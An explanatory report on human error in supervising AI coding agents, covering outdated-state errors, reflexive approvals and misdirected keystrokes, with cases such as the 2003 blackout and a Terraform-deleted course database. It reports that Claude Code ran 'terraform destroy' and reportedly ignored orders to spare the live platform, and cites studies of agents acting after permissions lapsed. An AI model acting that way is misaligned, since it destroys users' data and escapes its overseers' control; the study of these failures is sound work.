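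A vendor could measure the rate much as Adelman and colleagues did. It could search its logs for messages that a user sends to one session, interrupts or withdraws, and then resends in similar words to another a few minutes later. It would need to ask some of those users promptly what had happened, because people also send the same request to two agents on purpose. The count would miss errors the user didn't notice.

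The 2019 trial is a reason not to assume that hiding all but one session would help, but it is much weaker evidence that the number of agents doesn't matter. Limiting clinicians to one record did not reduce the number of patients in their care, so it was like showing a developer one session at a time while the other three agents keep working. Closing those three sessions would also remove three sources of prompts and interruptions. The 2% increase for each additional patient is a closer comparison to closing sessions, although patients don't send approval prompts.

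A developer may also have less time than a clinician to recover from an error. The hospital method counts orders that a clinician withdrew within 10 minutes, and nurses and pharmacists catch some errors that the clinician misses. An agent may act on an instruction within seconds. The GitLab engineer noticed the error almost at once and still lost 300 GB, so a developer can't rely on noticing an error quickly unless the action is reversible.

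An agent can sometimes catch a person's error, as a pharmacist can. In the X-ray experiments described earlier, an agent noticed that the human had given the wrong data folder. An agent that is editing a slide show will probably find "use the test database for the login page" strange, and it may ask what the user means. But "yes, go ahead", "delete the old one" and "stop" make sense in almost any session. The developer may know exactly which agent they mean, but nothing in the message would let the wrong agent detect the error.

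Naming the object in the instruction therefore takes little effort and can prevent harm. "Delete the old export folder in billing-test" can fail harmlessly in a session where no such folder exists. Sessions called "api-fix-1" and "api-fix-2" are easy to confuse, as GitLab's two servers were. Clearly different session names and colours should help for the same reason that "Wendysgirl" did, though the hospital studies didn't test them on agents.

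Identity re-entry would probably help people who supervise agents too, if designers use it sparingly. A tool could require the user to type the project's name before an agent deletes a database or changes a live system. Requiring this for every prompt would take far too much time, judging by the emergency departments, and people might start typing the name as automatically as they press Enter. The name should also be different for each session. If four agents are working on copies of the same project, typing the project's name would not reveal that the user was in the wrong session.

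## Acting on outdated information, and forgetting to restore a setting

An outdated-state error is an action that would have been right earlier but is now wrong, such as opening the inlet valve on a tank that filled while the operator was on the phone.

This can happen in three ways:

- The display is old. A screen may go on showing the last value it received before a sensor or computer failed. This is a fault of the system, since the supervisor reads the screen correctly.
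- The supervisor's memory is old. The screen would show the change, but the supervisor acts on what they saw earlier. This is a lapse if they forgot to look again or forgot something they had done themselves. If they assumed that nothing had changed, it is a mistake.
- The world changes between approval and execution. The supervisor approves an action that is right at that moment, and the agent carries it out after it has become wrong. Unless the supervisor had reason to expect the change, the fault lies with a system that let an old approval stand.

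Forgetting to restore a setting after a short job is a lapse that often leads people to act on outdated information, because anyone who later assumes that the setting is normal will be wrong.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit parts of the United States and Canada where about 50 million people lived. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how someone in one control room forgot to restore a setting that afternoon and how the alarm system in another control room failed.

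Someone at MISO, which oversaw grid reliability for several Midwestern utilities, forgot to restore a setting. MISO's state estimator, a program that turns raw measurements into a consistent picture of the grid, normally ran every five minutes. A second program used this picture to work out whether the grid could survive the loss of another line or power station.

At about 12:15, the estimator produced a result with too large an error because it was using outdated information that showed an out-of-service power line as working. An analyst switched off the automatic trigger while he looked into the problem. He corrected the line's status, ran both programs by hand, and had good results from both by 13:07. He then went to lunch without switching the trigger back on.

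This was a clear lapse, since the analyst's plan was sound but he left out the last step, turning the trigger back on. That step is probably the easiest to forget, because by then the person has what they wanted and nothing in a good result reminds them that the trigger is still off.

Staff discovered the omission at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again because another line had tripped at 14:02 and its status did not reach the estimator automatically. At 15:09 a MISO operator wrongly said the line was in service, and an engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to get a result on that basis. The operator then phoned the neighbouring grid operator and learned that the line was out. The tools produced a correct analysis at 15:41 and were running automatically again by 16:04, about two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

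MISO was effectively without these tools for almost four hours, but the lapse explains only part of that time. If the analyst had restored the trigger at 13:07, the estimator would probably have worked until the line tripped at 14:02 and then failed anyway. Staff would have started working on that failure a little over half an hour earlier. If the fix had still taken an hour, MISO would have had its warnings back shortly after the first of three major lines failed in northern Ohio at 15:05. It's hard to say whether an hour's warning would have been enough.

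Designers could make this kind of lapse much less harmful by letting people suspend a setting only for a fixed time. If the trigger had turned back on automatically after 30 minutes, forgetting to restore it would have mattered little. A time limit would also help a developer who turns off an agent's permission prompts for one job.

The three lines belonged to FirstEnergy, a utility whose alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. The control system generally went on collecting correct data, so the operators could have found the failures by checking individual screens. But they relied on alarms to know where to look, and a stalled alarm system shows no new alarms, just as a working one does when nothing is wrong.

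More of the display then failed. Two servers stopped, at 14:41 and 14:54, and screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds sometimes took as long as 59 seconds. Paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid measurement. Support staff restarted the main server at 15:08, saw all its processes running, and concluded that they had fixed the problem. The alarms still didn't work, but the staff did not ask the control room about them.

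At 14:32 a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had tripped and reconnected five minutes earlier. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. The Task Force concluded that operators unknowingly used "outdated system condition information" to discount what others told them. The officers of the Royal Majesty also trusted equipment that had failed without their noticing, but FirstEnergy's operators had callers giving them correct information.

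NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a technical report from the North American industry's reliability council, calls the operators "complicit" because they received no new alarms after 14:14 but took roughly 90 minutes to suspect a failure. This is a little harsh. They had clues, including the phone calls, but people are slow to notice that something is missing, as the pilots who lost their glideslope signal were. A more reliable remedy is an alarm that sounds when the alarm system itself fails. The Task Force notes that such alarms were possible and that FirstEnergy didn't have one.

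All three lines failed because they touched trees that had grown too tall, while carrying no more power than they were rated for. None of the errors above caused these failures, but the outdated information kept people from responding.

### Grigorev's database

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches free online courses in data engineering. On the night of 26 February 2026, the coding agent Claude Code deleted the database behind its course platform, which held two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published a detailed account of what had happened, and he added to it in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

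Grigorev used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, databases and other cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform keeps a record of what it has created, called the state file. Its "destroy" command deletes the resources in that record. By Grigorev's account, the loss happened like this:

1. He wanted to add a second website to the Terraform project that ran the course platform, to save perhaps $5–10 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the two apart, and he overruled it.
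2. He was working on a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing platform and set out to build everything again. The agent reported that it needed to create about a hundred resources, when Grigorev expected five or six. It was running without permission checks and had already started by the time he stopped it.
3. He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those.
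4. Meanwhile he copied an archive containing the old state file from the old laptop. Thinking that the agent had finished deleting, he pointed it to the archive so that it could compare the two sets of resources.
5. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one. Grigorev did not notice.
6. The agent was still deleting duplicates. It proposed running "terraform destroy" instead, which it described as "cleaner and simpler". This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he didn't stop it.

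The state file now listed the real course platform, so Terraform deleted the database, the network and the servers. Deleting the database also deleted its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

Fortune (2026) gives the root cause as a small set-up mistake on the new laptop. That explains the duplicates but doesn't fully explain the deletion. Before the agent unpacked the archive, the laptop's state file listed only what Terraform had just created, and "destroy" would have deleted only that. The command suited the earlier state, which makes this an outdated-state error. The older file was the accurate record of the platform, but Grigorev's belief about which file Terraform was using was out of date. "I wasn't aware the state had been swapped," he told Rootly.

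#### Lapse, misjudgement or agent error

Leaving the state file behind may have been a mistake rather than a lapse. Grigorev says he "forgot" it, which suggests a lapse, but he also says he assumed the file was in shared online storage. If so, he had no reason to plan to copy it.

His other errors were mostly misjudgements. He put two projects under one record, switched off the permission checks, and mentioned the archive without confirming that the agent had finished. Letting the "destroy" command run falls between a slip and a mistake, as outdated-state errors often do, but it is closer to a mistake because he considered the command and agreed with the agent's reason for it.

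Grigorev approved the command only by not objecting. In his written account, the agent said it would run the command, but in the interview he remembered the agent suggesting it. The difference may not have mattered, because with permission checks off the agent didn't need an answer. He also lists the destructive step as an "auto-approve" command, so Terraform presumably didn't require confirmation either.

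The agent made an error too. Grigorev told Rootly that he had ordered it to leave the live platform alone, delete only the new resources and show him the list first. If he remembers this correctly, the agent did not follow his instructions. He does not blame the agent, because he saw the command and could have stopped it. That is a fair view of who was responsible, but the command "terraform destroy" gave him no sign that the target had changed. The agent was better placed to check, because it had unpacked the archive.

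*From Evidence to Action* (2026) counts an agent's action as supported only if the information available beforehand establishes the right object and its present state. The agent argued that Terraform had created the duplicates and could therefore delete them cleanly. This was true, but it didn't establish what the state file listed by then.

Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage, which prevents a new laptop from starting with an empty record. He also reviews every plan and runs destructive commands himself. The review matters more, because a person who types "destroy" without checking the record can make the same error.

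### How fast a supervisor's memory goes out of date

While someone supervising several agents attends to one, what they remember about the others can go out of date. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, analysed a similar problem for search engines, which keep copies of web pages that change without notice. Their formula gives a rough idea of how quickly a supervisor's memory becomes unreliable.

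Suppose that relevant changes to an agent's work arrive at random, at an average rate r, and that the supervisor last looked a time t ago. Divide t into n short intervals. The chance of a change in any one of them is about rt/n, so the chance of no change at all is about (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. This approaches e^(−rt) as the intervals get shorter. The probability that the memory is outdated is therefore:

P = 1 − e^(−rt)

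If a supervisor visits five agents in turn for two minutes each, the supervisor's memory of an agent is eight minutes old by the next visit. If an agent has one relevant change every ten minutes on average, rt is 0.8, and the probability P that something relevant has changed since the last visit is about 0.55.

| Agents, visited for two minutes each | Age of the memory on return | Probability that it is outdated |
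|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 minutes | 0.18 |
| 3 | 4 minutes | 0.33 |
| 5 | 8 minutes | 0.55 |
| 10 | 18 minutes | 0.83 |

When the supervisor of five agents finishes a two-minute visit to one and turns to the next, the supervisor's memories of the agents are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 minutes old. The probabilities that these memories are outdated add up to about 1.5, so on average the supervisor is wrong about one or two of the agents. One-minute visits would reduce the probability for the oldest memory from 0.55 to 0.33, but would double the number of switches between agents.

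A supervisor who reads the screen on returning to an agent replaces the old memory with a new one, so P isn't the probability of an error. The supervisor risks an error by acting before reading, for example by typing "go ahead with the second option" when the agent has since revised its list of options.

The formula assumes that:

- the supervisor's information was correct at the last look
- changes arrive at a constant average rate
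- one change doesn't make another more or less likely
- no change later undoes itself

Cho and Garcia-Molina collected data from 270 sites over more than four months and found that treating changes as random described real web pages well. Agents may not follow the same pattern, and the rate of one change per ten minutes is only an illustration.

There is some evidence against the assumption that changes are independent. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, analysed errors in the logs of coding agents. In 78 test sessions containing 52 errors, a model that took earlier errors into account predicted later ones better than a model that did not. They call the analysis exploratory, and errors are only one kind of change. But if changes cluster, there are more long quiet periods at the same average rate. The formula then overstates the risk at a randomly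 chosen moment and understates it just after something has gone wrong. A supervisor should probably return to an agent that has just made an error before its regular turn.

An agent may also be busiest just after it receives an instruction, when the supervisor tends to look away. If so, even a two-minute-old memory could be less accurate than the table suggests.

Checking a fast-changing agent more often doesn't always help. Cho and Garcia-Molina found, to their surprise, that a search engine sometimes does worse when it revisits frequently changing pages more often than others, probably because its copies of those pages go out of date almost immediately. Having such an agent pause before important steps may work better than continuing to check on it.

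### Changes after approval

A supervisor with current information can still approve an action that is out of date by the time the agent carries it out. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and it is much older than AI agents. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent approved to mark an invoice as paid. If the company blocks the vendor a moment later, the approval no longer reflects what the company wants, but a simple system would still mark the invoice as paid.

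The gap between a request and the decision on it is often short. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 approval decisions using four prompt designs. The median decision took 16 to 39 seconds, depending on the design. If a relevant change happens every ten minutes on average, the chance of one during that time is about 3–6%. But a request can wait until someone returns from a meeting, and after an hour the chance is over 99%.

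Agents can't be relied on to notice that a permission has ended. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested five models on tasks in which a permission ended after the agent had seen it. Without a notice, all five usually went ahead with the action, even when they could have discovered the change with their tools. A timely notice prevented nearly all of these actions for the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer for Qwen and Gemma.

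Agents also act on outdated checks. The 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* points out that a web page can change between a browser agent's plan and its action. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Lilienthal and Hong combined three countermeasures, including rewritten prompts and monitoring for changes, which reduced the share of runs with such a flaw only from 12% to 8%.

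### Tying an approval to the action and the state

A stronger remedy is to make each approval valid only for one exact action in one exact state, and to have ordinary software enforce this. A set of lecture slides, UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, shows how this could work for an agent that publishes a make-up quiz:

1. The program writes out the exact action, including the quiz, the students and the opening and closing times. It also records the facts that make the action acceptable, such as that nobody has attempted the quiz yet.
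2. It computes a digest of this request, a short code that changes if any detail changes. The teacher's approval applies only to that digest.
3. The approval works once and expires after 15 minutes.
4. Immediately before publishing, the program checks the details and the facts again. If any of them has changed, it stops and prepares a new request.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that stores a complete copy of a request while the agent waits for approval or does other work. The copy ensures that the action that runs is the one the person approved, but this isn't enough, because the copy doesn't show whether the world has changed since.

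*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) compared these arrangements on 10,302 computer-generated cases. In 4,403 of them, a change after approval should have stopped the action.

| What the system compared at execution | Invalid actions it let through |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it checked only at approval | 4,403 (100%) |
| The action | 2,665 (61%) |
| The state | 1,719 (39%) |
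| The action and the state | 0 |

All four arrangements let through all 5,899 actions that were still valid. The zero is less impressive because the changes were of kinds that the full system was built to detect. Shu acknowledges that such a system can't enforce a condition it does not observe.

This remedy would probably have saved Grigorev's database if he had been using permission checks. An approval of "destroy" tied to the contents of the state file would have become invalid when the agent replaced the file. A new request listing what Terraform was about to delete would have included the database. The remedy also works outside software. A valve controller could store the tank level the operator saw and keep the inlet closed if the tank has filled since then.

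Supervisors also forget their own earlier restrictions. Hossain and colleagues recommend repeating the restriction word for word in the prompt, so that the supervisor doesn't have to remember it. Unsafe approvals fell from 43% to 33% when they added the original restriction and a full history of the agent's actions to the prompt. Because they added both at once, the study doesn't show how much of the drop came from the restriction.

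### The cost when the state changes often

Each time the system refuses an outdated approval, the supervisor has to review another request. If changes arrive at rate r and a time d passes between showing the request and executing the action, the approval is still valid with probability e^(−rd). Under the same assumptions, the supervisor needs an average of e^(rd) approvals to get one action through.

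If a person takes 39 seconds to decide and must approve again whenever the project changes in that time, one change every ten minutes leads to an average of about 1.07 approvals per action, which is hardly a burden. In a busy shared project with two changes a minute, the average rises to about 3.7. The extra prompts take time and also encourage people to approve out of habit.

Designers can reduce refusals by tying approvals only to facts that matter. An earlier version of Shu's system also compared an internal identifier that other software sometimes regenerated without changing anyone's permissions, so it refused legitimate actions. But if designers leave out a fact that matters, the check will pass when it should fail. In Grigorev's case, a system that recorded the command and the folder but not the contents of the state file would not have detected the problem.

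Another option is to prevent the state from changing while the supervisor decides, for example by locking a file. This avoids repeated requests but makes everyone else who needs the file wait. Without a lock, the final check and the action should be a single step, because otherwise something can change between them. Many databases support this, but it is harder with an email or a valve.

Orders to stop should be exempt from this, because a supervisor who tells an agent to stop deleting files wants it to stop even if it has moved to a different folder since the screen last refreshed.

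## Reflexive approvals and misdirected keystrokes

Tying an approval to one exact action is little help if the person never meant to approve it. A log may record "approved" after any of these events:

- a considered approval, in which the person read the request, judged it safe and was wrong
- a habitual approval, in which the person pressed the approving key without reading the request
- a misdirected keystroke, in which the person pressed a key for some other purpose, such as sending a message, and it approved the request

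### Which of these are slips

Approving a harmful action after considering it is a mistake rather than a slip, because the person gave the order they meant to give. The design of the prompt may still be the main cause. Of the 290 reports of file damage collected in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so even someone who read the prompt carefully could approve the command without knowing its effect.

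A misdirected keystroke is a slip. By the working test, the person would say at once "I was sending a message".

Habitual approvals are harder to classify, because a capture error occurs only when a habit replaces an intention. Suppose a developer spends the morning approving an agent's commands for a throwaway script without reading them. In the afternoon the developer moves to a payment system and means to read every request, but presses Enter before reading the next one. That approval is a capture error, while the morning's approvals were not, because the developer had decided that the script's commands weren't worth reading. If that decision was bad, it was a mistake. Many people have probably never decided whether to read requests, and their approvals fit neither category.

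Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than others. This may be because they use agents more, but ignorance of the risks doesn't seem to explain the habit.

People who keep approving a request may not want it approved. Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval can come from fatigue or pressure to deliver, and they argue that a tool should not treat repeated clicks on "allow" as evidence that the user wants it to approve such requests automatically in future.

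### What the logs leave out

For each permission decision, Claude Code can log the tool, the time, whether the request was accepted or rejected, and where the decision came from, such as a stored rule or the user. None of the fields Anthropic lists shows whether the user read the request or was typing something else.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, similarly records "approved" with "user" as the source. Vaughan (2026) says in *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* that such records let an organisation prove that every shell command had either a matching rule or "an explicit human click". The records may well prove the click, but an auditor can't infer from it that anyone judged the command safe.

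Response times would help a little in telling the three events apart. Claude Code can record how long it waited for each permission decision, but only through a tracing feature that Anthropic labels as beta and leaves off by default. People take roughly 200 milliseconds to react to something they see, and longer to read it, so an approval that arrives 80 milliseconds after the prompt is almost certainly a misdirected keystroke. An approval after one second could be any of the three. After two minutes, the person may have studied the command or been away from the keyboard.

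A vendor could learn more by checking what happened just before and after the approval. Unsent text in the message box suggests a misdirected keystroke, and an interruption a few seconds later suggests that the user didn't want the action. The vendor would still have to ask some users what they had meant to do, as the hospital researchers did.

### Anthropic's approval rates and tester study

In Anthropic's figures from August 2026, users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many users click reflexively, while acknowledging that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The figures are ambiguous because a careful user would approve nearly all of those commands too. For example, if one prompt in 100 deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

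A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is inattentive. In one Codex mode, a separate agent reviews the actions that need approval in place of the user. OpenAI reports that this agent approves around 99% of them, even though it doesn't get bored or rush to finish. To measure inattention, researchers need a request that every reviewer should refuse.

Anthropic planted dangerous permission requests in a study of 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved.

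Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

With this many testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. The artificial setting is a more serious reason for doubt. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so some may have read the command and approved it because damage to a test environment didn't matter. People would probably be more careful with their own files, though perhaps not by much. Another reason for doubt is that Anthropic was testing its own product.

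Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, and fast clickers may have been careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to plant the command. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with repetition building a habit, but differences between the testers could explain part of it.

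Even if repetition caused the whole fall in refusals, it would explain only about 36 of the 910 bad approvals. If all 1,053 testers had refused at the early rate of 17%, about 179 would have refused instead of 143. Most of the testers who approved would have done so early in the session too. They may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work, or they may not have cared.

Some testers seem to have read dangerous commands and approved them because they misjudged them. Testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the automated check blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 it missed (5%). If everyone who read a command had recognised the danger, the two rates should have been about the same. The commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too. Six refusals are too few to estimate how many testers read a command and misjudged it.

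Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to ordinary work, but flagged sessions are not typical, and a model graded the harm. Some of the harmful actions in the manual sessions may never have triggered an approval prompt, because many users have stored rules that approve commands in advance.

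### A game about spotting threats

People do much better when they are looking for danger. Alex Wauters made a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. The average player caught 66.3% of the threats. In 7% of plays, the player approved every command.

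The game was much easier than real supervision in one respect, because about 34% of the commands were threats and players knew to expect them. People generally miss more targets when targets are rare. The time pressure was artificial and probably made players perform worse. Players also chose to take part, and one person could play many times.

The catch rate partly reflects how readily players refused commands. Players caught every threat in 35.2% of plays, but they did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands in only 20.8% of all plays. They blocked three of the safe commands between 43% and 59% of the time, and a developer who refused routine commands that often would get little done.

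Comparing the game's 66.3% directly with Anthropic's 13.6% is misleading, because many of the game's threats were subtle. A closer comparison uses only the threats that Wauters classed as obviously destructive. Players missed 11.7% of those, while Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of commands that were supposed to be clearly dangerous.

The people and the commands were different, and the players' readiness to refuse accounts for some of the gap. But the gap is so large that lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain most of the testers' approvals. Many testers could probably have recognised the danger if they had been looking for it, which suggests that they approved more out of habit or indifference than after considering the command.

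Players' miss rates fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end. Fatigue seems an unlikely cause of the rise, because an average play lasted only about ten decisions. Wauters suggests that players may have been rushing to fit in more commands before time ran out.

### Habit or earned trust

Someone who stops reading because 500 requests in a row were harmless may be making a reasonable choice. *Habituation at the Gate* tried to separate this kind of earned trust from habit in code review. Reviewers whose approval rate rose the most also cut their comments, while those whose rate stayed about the same did not.

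The study takes this as a sign of habit, since a reviewer who merely trusted the agent more would have kept inspecting the code just as closely. I don't find this very convincing, because a reviewer who reads just as closely but finds fewer faults would also leave fewer comments. The study also didn't directly measure whether the agents' code improved, and it acknowledges that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved.

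Planting a dangerous command doesn't fully distinguish reflexive approval from sensible trust either, because a person who sensibly reads less after an agent's good record will also approve the rare bad request. But the test measures how often people miss such requests, which approval rates alone can't.

### Prompts that appear while someone is typing

A person can misdirect a keystroke without being in the habit of approving prompts. The Cursor user who lost files was only trying to send a message when a prompt appeared and received the Enter keypress instead. In *1.5.5 Popup grabbing &lt;enter&gt; key again wiping out code*, the user adds that Cursor had fixed this bug for a while but it had come back.

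*ENTER for search interface conflicts with ENTER for agent approval dialog* describes the same slip during a chat search. The user was pressing Enter to search through a chat when an approval prompt appeared, and one of those presses approved it. Cursor's staff called this a known class of conflict.

A misdirected keystroke can also reject a command that the user wanted to approve. In *Queing the next messages cancels dialog to run the command*, Eugen was writing a message when the agent asked to run a command. He pressed Command+Enter to send the message, and this cancelled the command. A logged rejection is therefore no better evidence of what the user wanted than a logged approval. Eugen also seems to have written the report about the search box, so these posts show that such errors can happen but not how often they do.

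A third report, *CMD+Enter confirms deletion instead of sending new message to the agent*, describes a more ordinary mode error. The agent had asked for permission to delete some files, and the user didn't agree. The user typed a new task and pressed Command and Enter to send it. Nothing seemed to happen, so the user tried a few more times, and the agent deleted some of the files.

The deletion prompt was still open but off-screen, and Cursor's staff confirmed that it captured the shortcut. The user had plenty of time to notice a change, but nothing on the screen showed that the keys now did something else. The user restored the files.

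Claude Code had a related bug, which version 2.1.235 fixed. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.235 Major Updates* (2026), pressing Shift+Tab in the comment field of a permission prompt approved the edit and allowed edits for the rest of the session, when it should have closed the field. A user who noticed only the unwanted edit could have undone it without realising that the agent no longer needed permission for the next one.

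Designers could prevent many of these slips by never letting Enter approve anything, but some users want Enter to approve commands. In *Enter key short cut not working on macOS to run terminal command*, users of Cursor 1.5.8 and 1.5.9 complained that it had stopped doing so. One wrote that "the natural muscle memory is to just hit Return to confirm". Another user in the discussion had run a command unintentionally several times.

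The new behaviour had also caused a different kind of misdirected keystroke. When a prompt appeared, Cursor moved the keyboard focus to the open file, so people writing a message ended up typing into their code. Staff later said that an upcoming release would fix the focus and that Enter would work.

### The delay in Crush

Crush, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, lets users answer a permission prompt with a single letter. Pressing "a" allows the action, "s" allows it for the whole session, and "d" denies it. Enter confirms the highlighted option, which is initially "allow". Someone who is typing when the prompt appears could therefore answer it in the middle of a word.

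Klukas, in *fix(permissions): ignore all keys briefly after dialog opens*, added a short delay:

1. When the prompt opens, Crush starts a timer of 200 milliseconds.
2. If the user presses a key before the timer runs out, Crush discards the keypress and restarts the timer.
3. When 200 milliseconds have passed without a keypress, the prompt starts accepting keys.
4. If that hasn't happened within 1.5 seconds of the prompt opening, the prompt starts accepting keys anyway. Otherwise, a key that someone was holding down could block it indefinitely.

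How well this works depends on the typist's rhythm. If someone types steadily, with g milliseconds between keypresses, and the prompt opens at a random moment, the next keypress is equally likely to come at any time from 0 to g milliseconds later.

When someone types a key every 150 milliseconds, each keypress comes before the timer runs out, so the delay lasts until the 1.5-second limit. Crush discards ten keypresses, and the eleventh reaches the prompt between 1.5 and 1.65 seconds after it opened. By then most people will have seen the prompt, or at least noticed that their letters have stopped appearing.

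When keypresses are 300 milliseconds apart, the first one after the prompt opens has a one in three chance (100/300) of coming at least 200 milliseconds after the opening and reaching the prompt. If it comes sooner, Crush discards it and restarts the timer, but the next keypress comes 300 milliseconds later and reaches the prompt. Crush therefore discards at most one keypress, and the prompt receives a key within half a second of opening.

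If the gap between keypresses is a steady g milliseconds, and g is greater than 200, the chance that the next keypress reaches the prompt is 1 − 200/g. Typing speeds below assume the usual five characters per word.

| Time between keys | Typing speed | Keypresses discarded | Chance that the next key reaches the prompt | When the first key reaches the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 80 words per minute | 10 | 0% | 1.5 to 1.65 seconds |
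| 250 ms | 48 words per minute | 0 or 1 | 20% | 0.2 to 0.45 seconds |
| 300 ms | 40 words per minute | 0 or 1 | 33% | 0.2 to 0.5 seconds |
| 400 ms | 30 words per minute | 0 or 1 | 50% | 0.2 to 0.6 seconds |

The delay protects someone typing slightly faster than 60 words per minute (200 milliseconds between keys) for a second and a half, but someone typing slightly slower may get only a fifth of a second. Forty words per minute is not unusual, so the delay fails to protect many ordinary typists. Slower typists may also be more likely to look at the keyboard, and so see the prompt later.

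A keystroke that reaches the prompt does harm only if the prompt accepts it as an answer. About 15% of the characters in ordinary English text, counting spaces, are "a", "s" or "d", the keys that answer the prompt. If a slow typist types four more characters before noticing the prompt, and we treat the characters as independent, the chance that at least one of them answers it is 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%. Roughly three-quarters of those answers would grant permission, because "a" and "s", which grant it, are more common than "d".

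Real typing is less steady than this, which weakens the protection for fast typists too. The prompt starts accepting keys after a 200-millisecond pause in typing and keeps accepting them from then on. People often pause before pressing Enter to send a message. Suppose a fast typist finishes a sentence, rereads it for half a second and presses Enter. If the prompt opens at a random moment during that pause, the chance that it receives the Enter is 1 − 200/500, or 60%, and if "allow" is highlighted, the keystroke approves the action. The typist might notice the prompt in time, but would have at most half a second.

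*Friday patch*, the release notes for this change from Crush's maker, Charm, says that Crush ignores keypresses for up to 350 milliseconds after the prompt appears, but the code in that release uses 200 milliseconds and 1.5 seconds. Compared with that code, a fixed delay of 350 milliseconds would protect the typist who presses a key every 300 milliseconds slightly better, because the first key would reach the prompt after 350 to 650 milliseconds. It would protect the typist who presses a key every 150 milliseconds much less, because a key would get through within half a second.

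Charm could lengthen the quiet period to 500 milliseconds, which would protect the 300-millisecond typist until the 1.5-second limit. But someone who was waiting for the prompt and pressed "a" after 400 milliseconds would get no response and would have to wait another half second. People the delay protects also lose text, because Crush discards their keypresses instead of adding them to the message. At 80 words per minute, they lose about ten characters.

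A Cursor user suggested a remedy that doesn't depend on typing speed. If someone has started writing a message, the prompt would not appear until they sent it. The user pointed out that a person typing new instructions is already thinking ahead of the agent and may be about to make its request irrelevant. The agent would have to wait, however, which could be a nuisance if the person left a message half-written and walked away.

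## How often slips occur, and what prevents or catches them

Every remedy for slips has a drawback. Crush's delay adds a fraction of a second to each prompt, and a second approver takes up a colleague's time. Whether a remedy is worthwhile depends partly on how often people slip, and nobody has measured this for supervisors of AI agents. The most developed estimates come from nuclear power, where safety analysts assign a probability to each human error that could contribute to an accident.

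### Human error probability

A human error probability is the number of errors of a given kind divided by the number of opportunities for it. If operators reach for a switch 1,000 times and pick the wrong one three times, the probability is 0.003. So a developer who makes two mode errors a week may be careful or careless, depending on how many of that week's inputs depended on the mode.

The best-known way of estimating these probabilities is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An analyst using it works roughly as follows:

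1. Break the job into steps and look for places where an error is likely.
2. Look up a probability for each error in the handbook's tables, and adjust it for conditions such as stress.
3. Estimate the chance that nobody will notice and correct the error.
4. Combine the steps in a tree of successes and failures.

Hanover College's *PSY 330 Human Factors* (2000) reports tabulated error probabilities of 0.003 for selecting the wrong control from a group of identical, labelled ones, and 0.5 for turning a control the wrong way when the person is under stress and the control works the opposite way to what most people expect. These are different errors, but the gap of more than 150 times suggests that the chance of a slip depends heavily on the design and the situation.

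Swain and Guttmann drew on plants, simulators, military and industrial records, laboratory tasks and expert opinion. They modestly claimed that the results were good enough to compare designs and to make "gross comparisons among plants".

SPAR-H, a simpler method, starts with a standard error probability of 0.001 for an action, which analysts then adjust for the circumstances. Yang and Park (2026) use this standard value as their baseline in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*.

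The NRC has since developed a more detailed method, IDHEAS-ECA. The analyst identifies the tasks that must succeed and considers how each could fail in detection, understanding, decision-making, action execution or coordination between teams. Twenty factors, including interruption and multitasking, can raise the estimated probability of failure. The analyst would usually classify a misdirected keystroke as a failure of execution and a mistake as a failure of understanding or decision-making.

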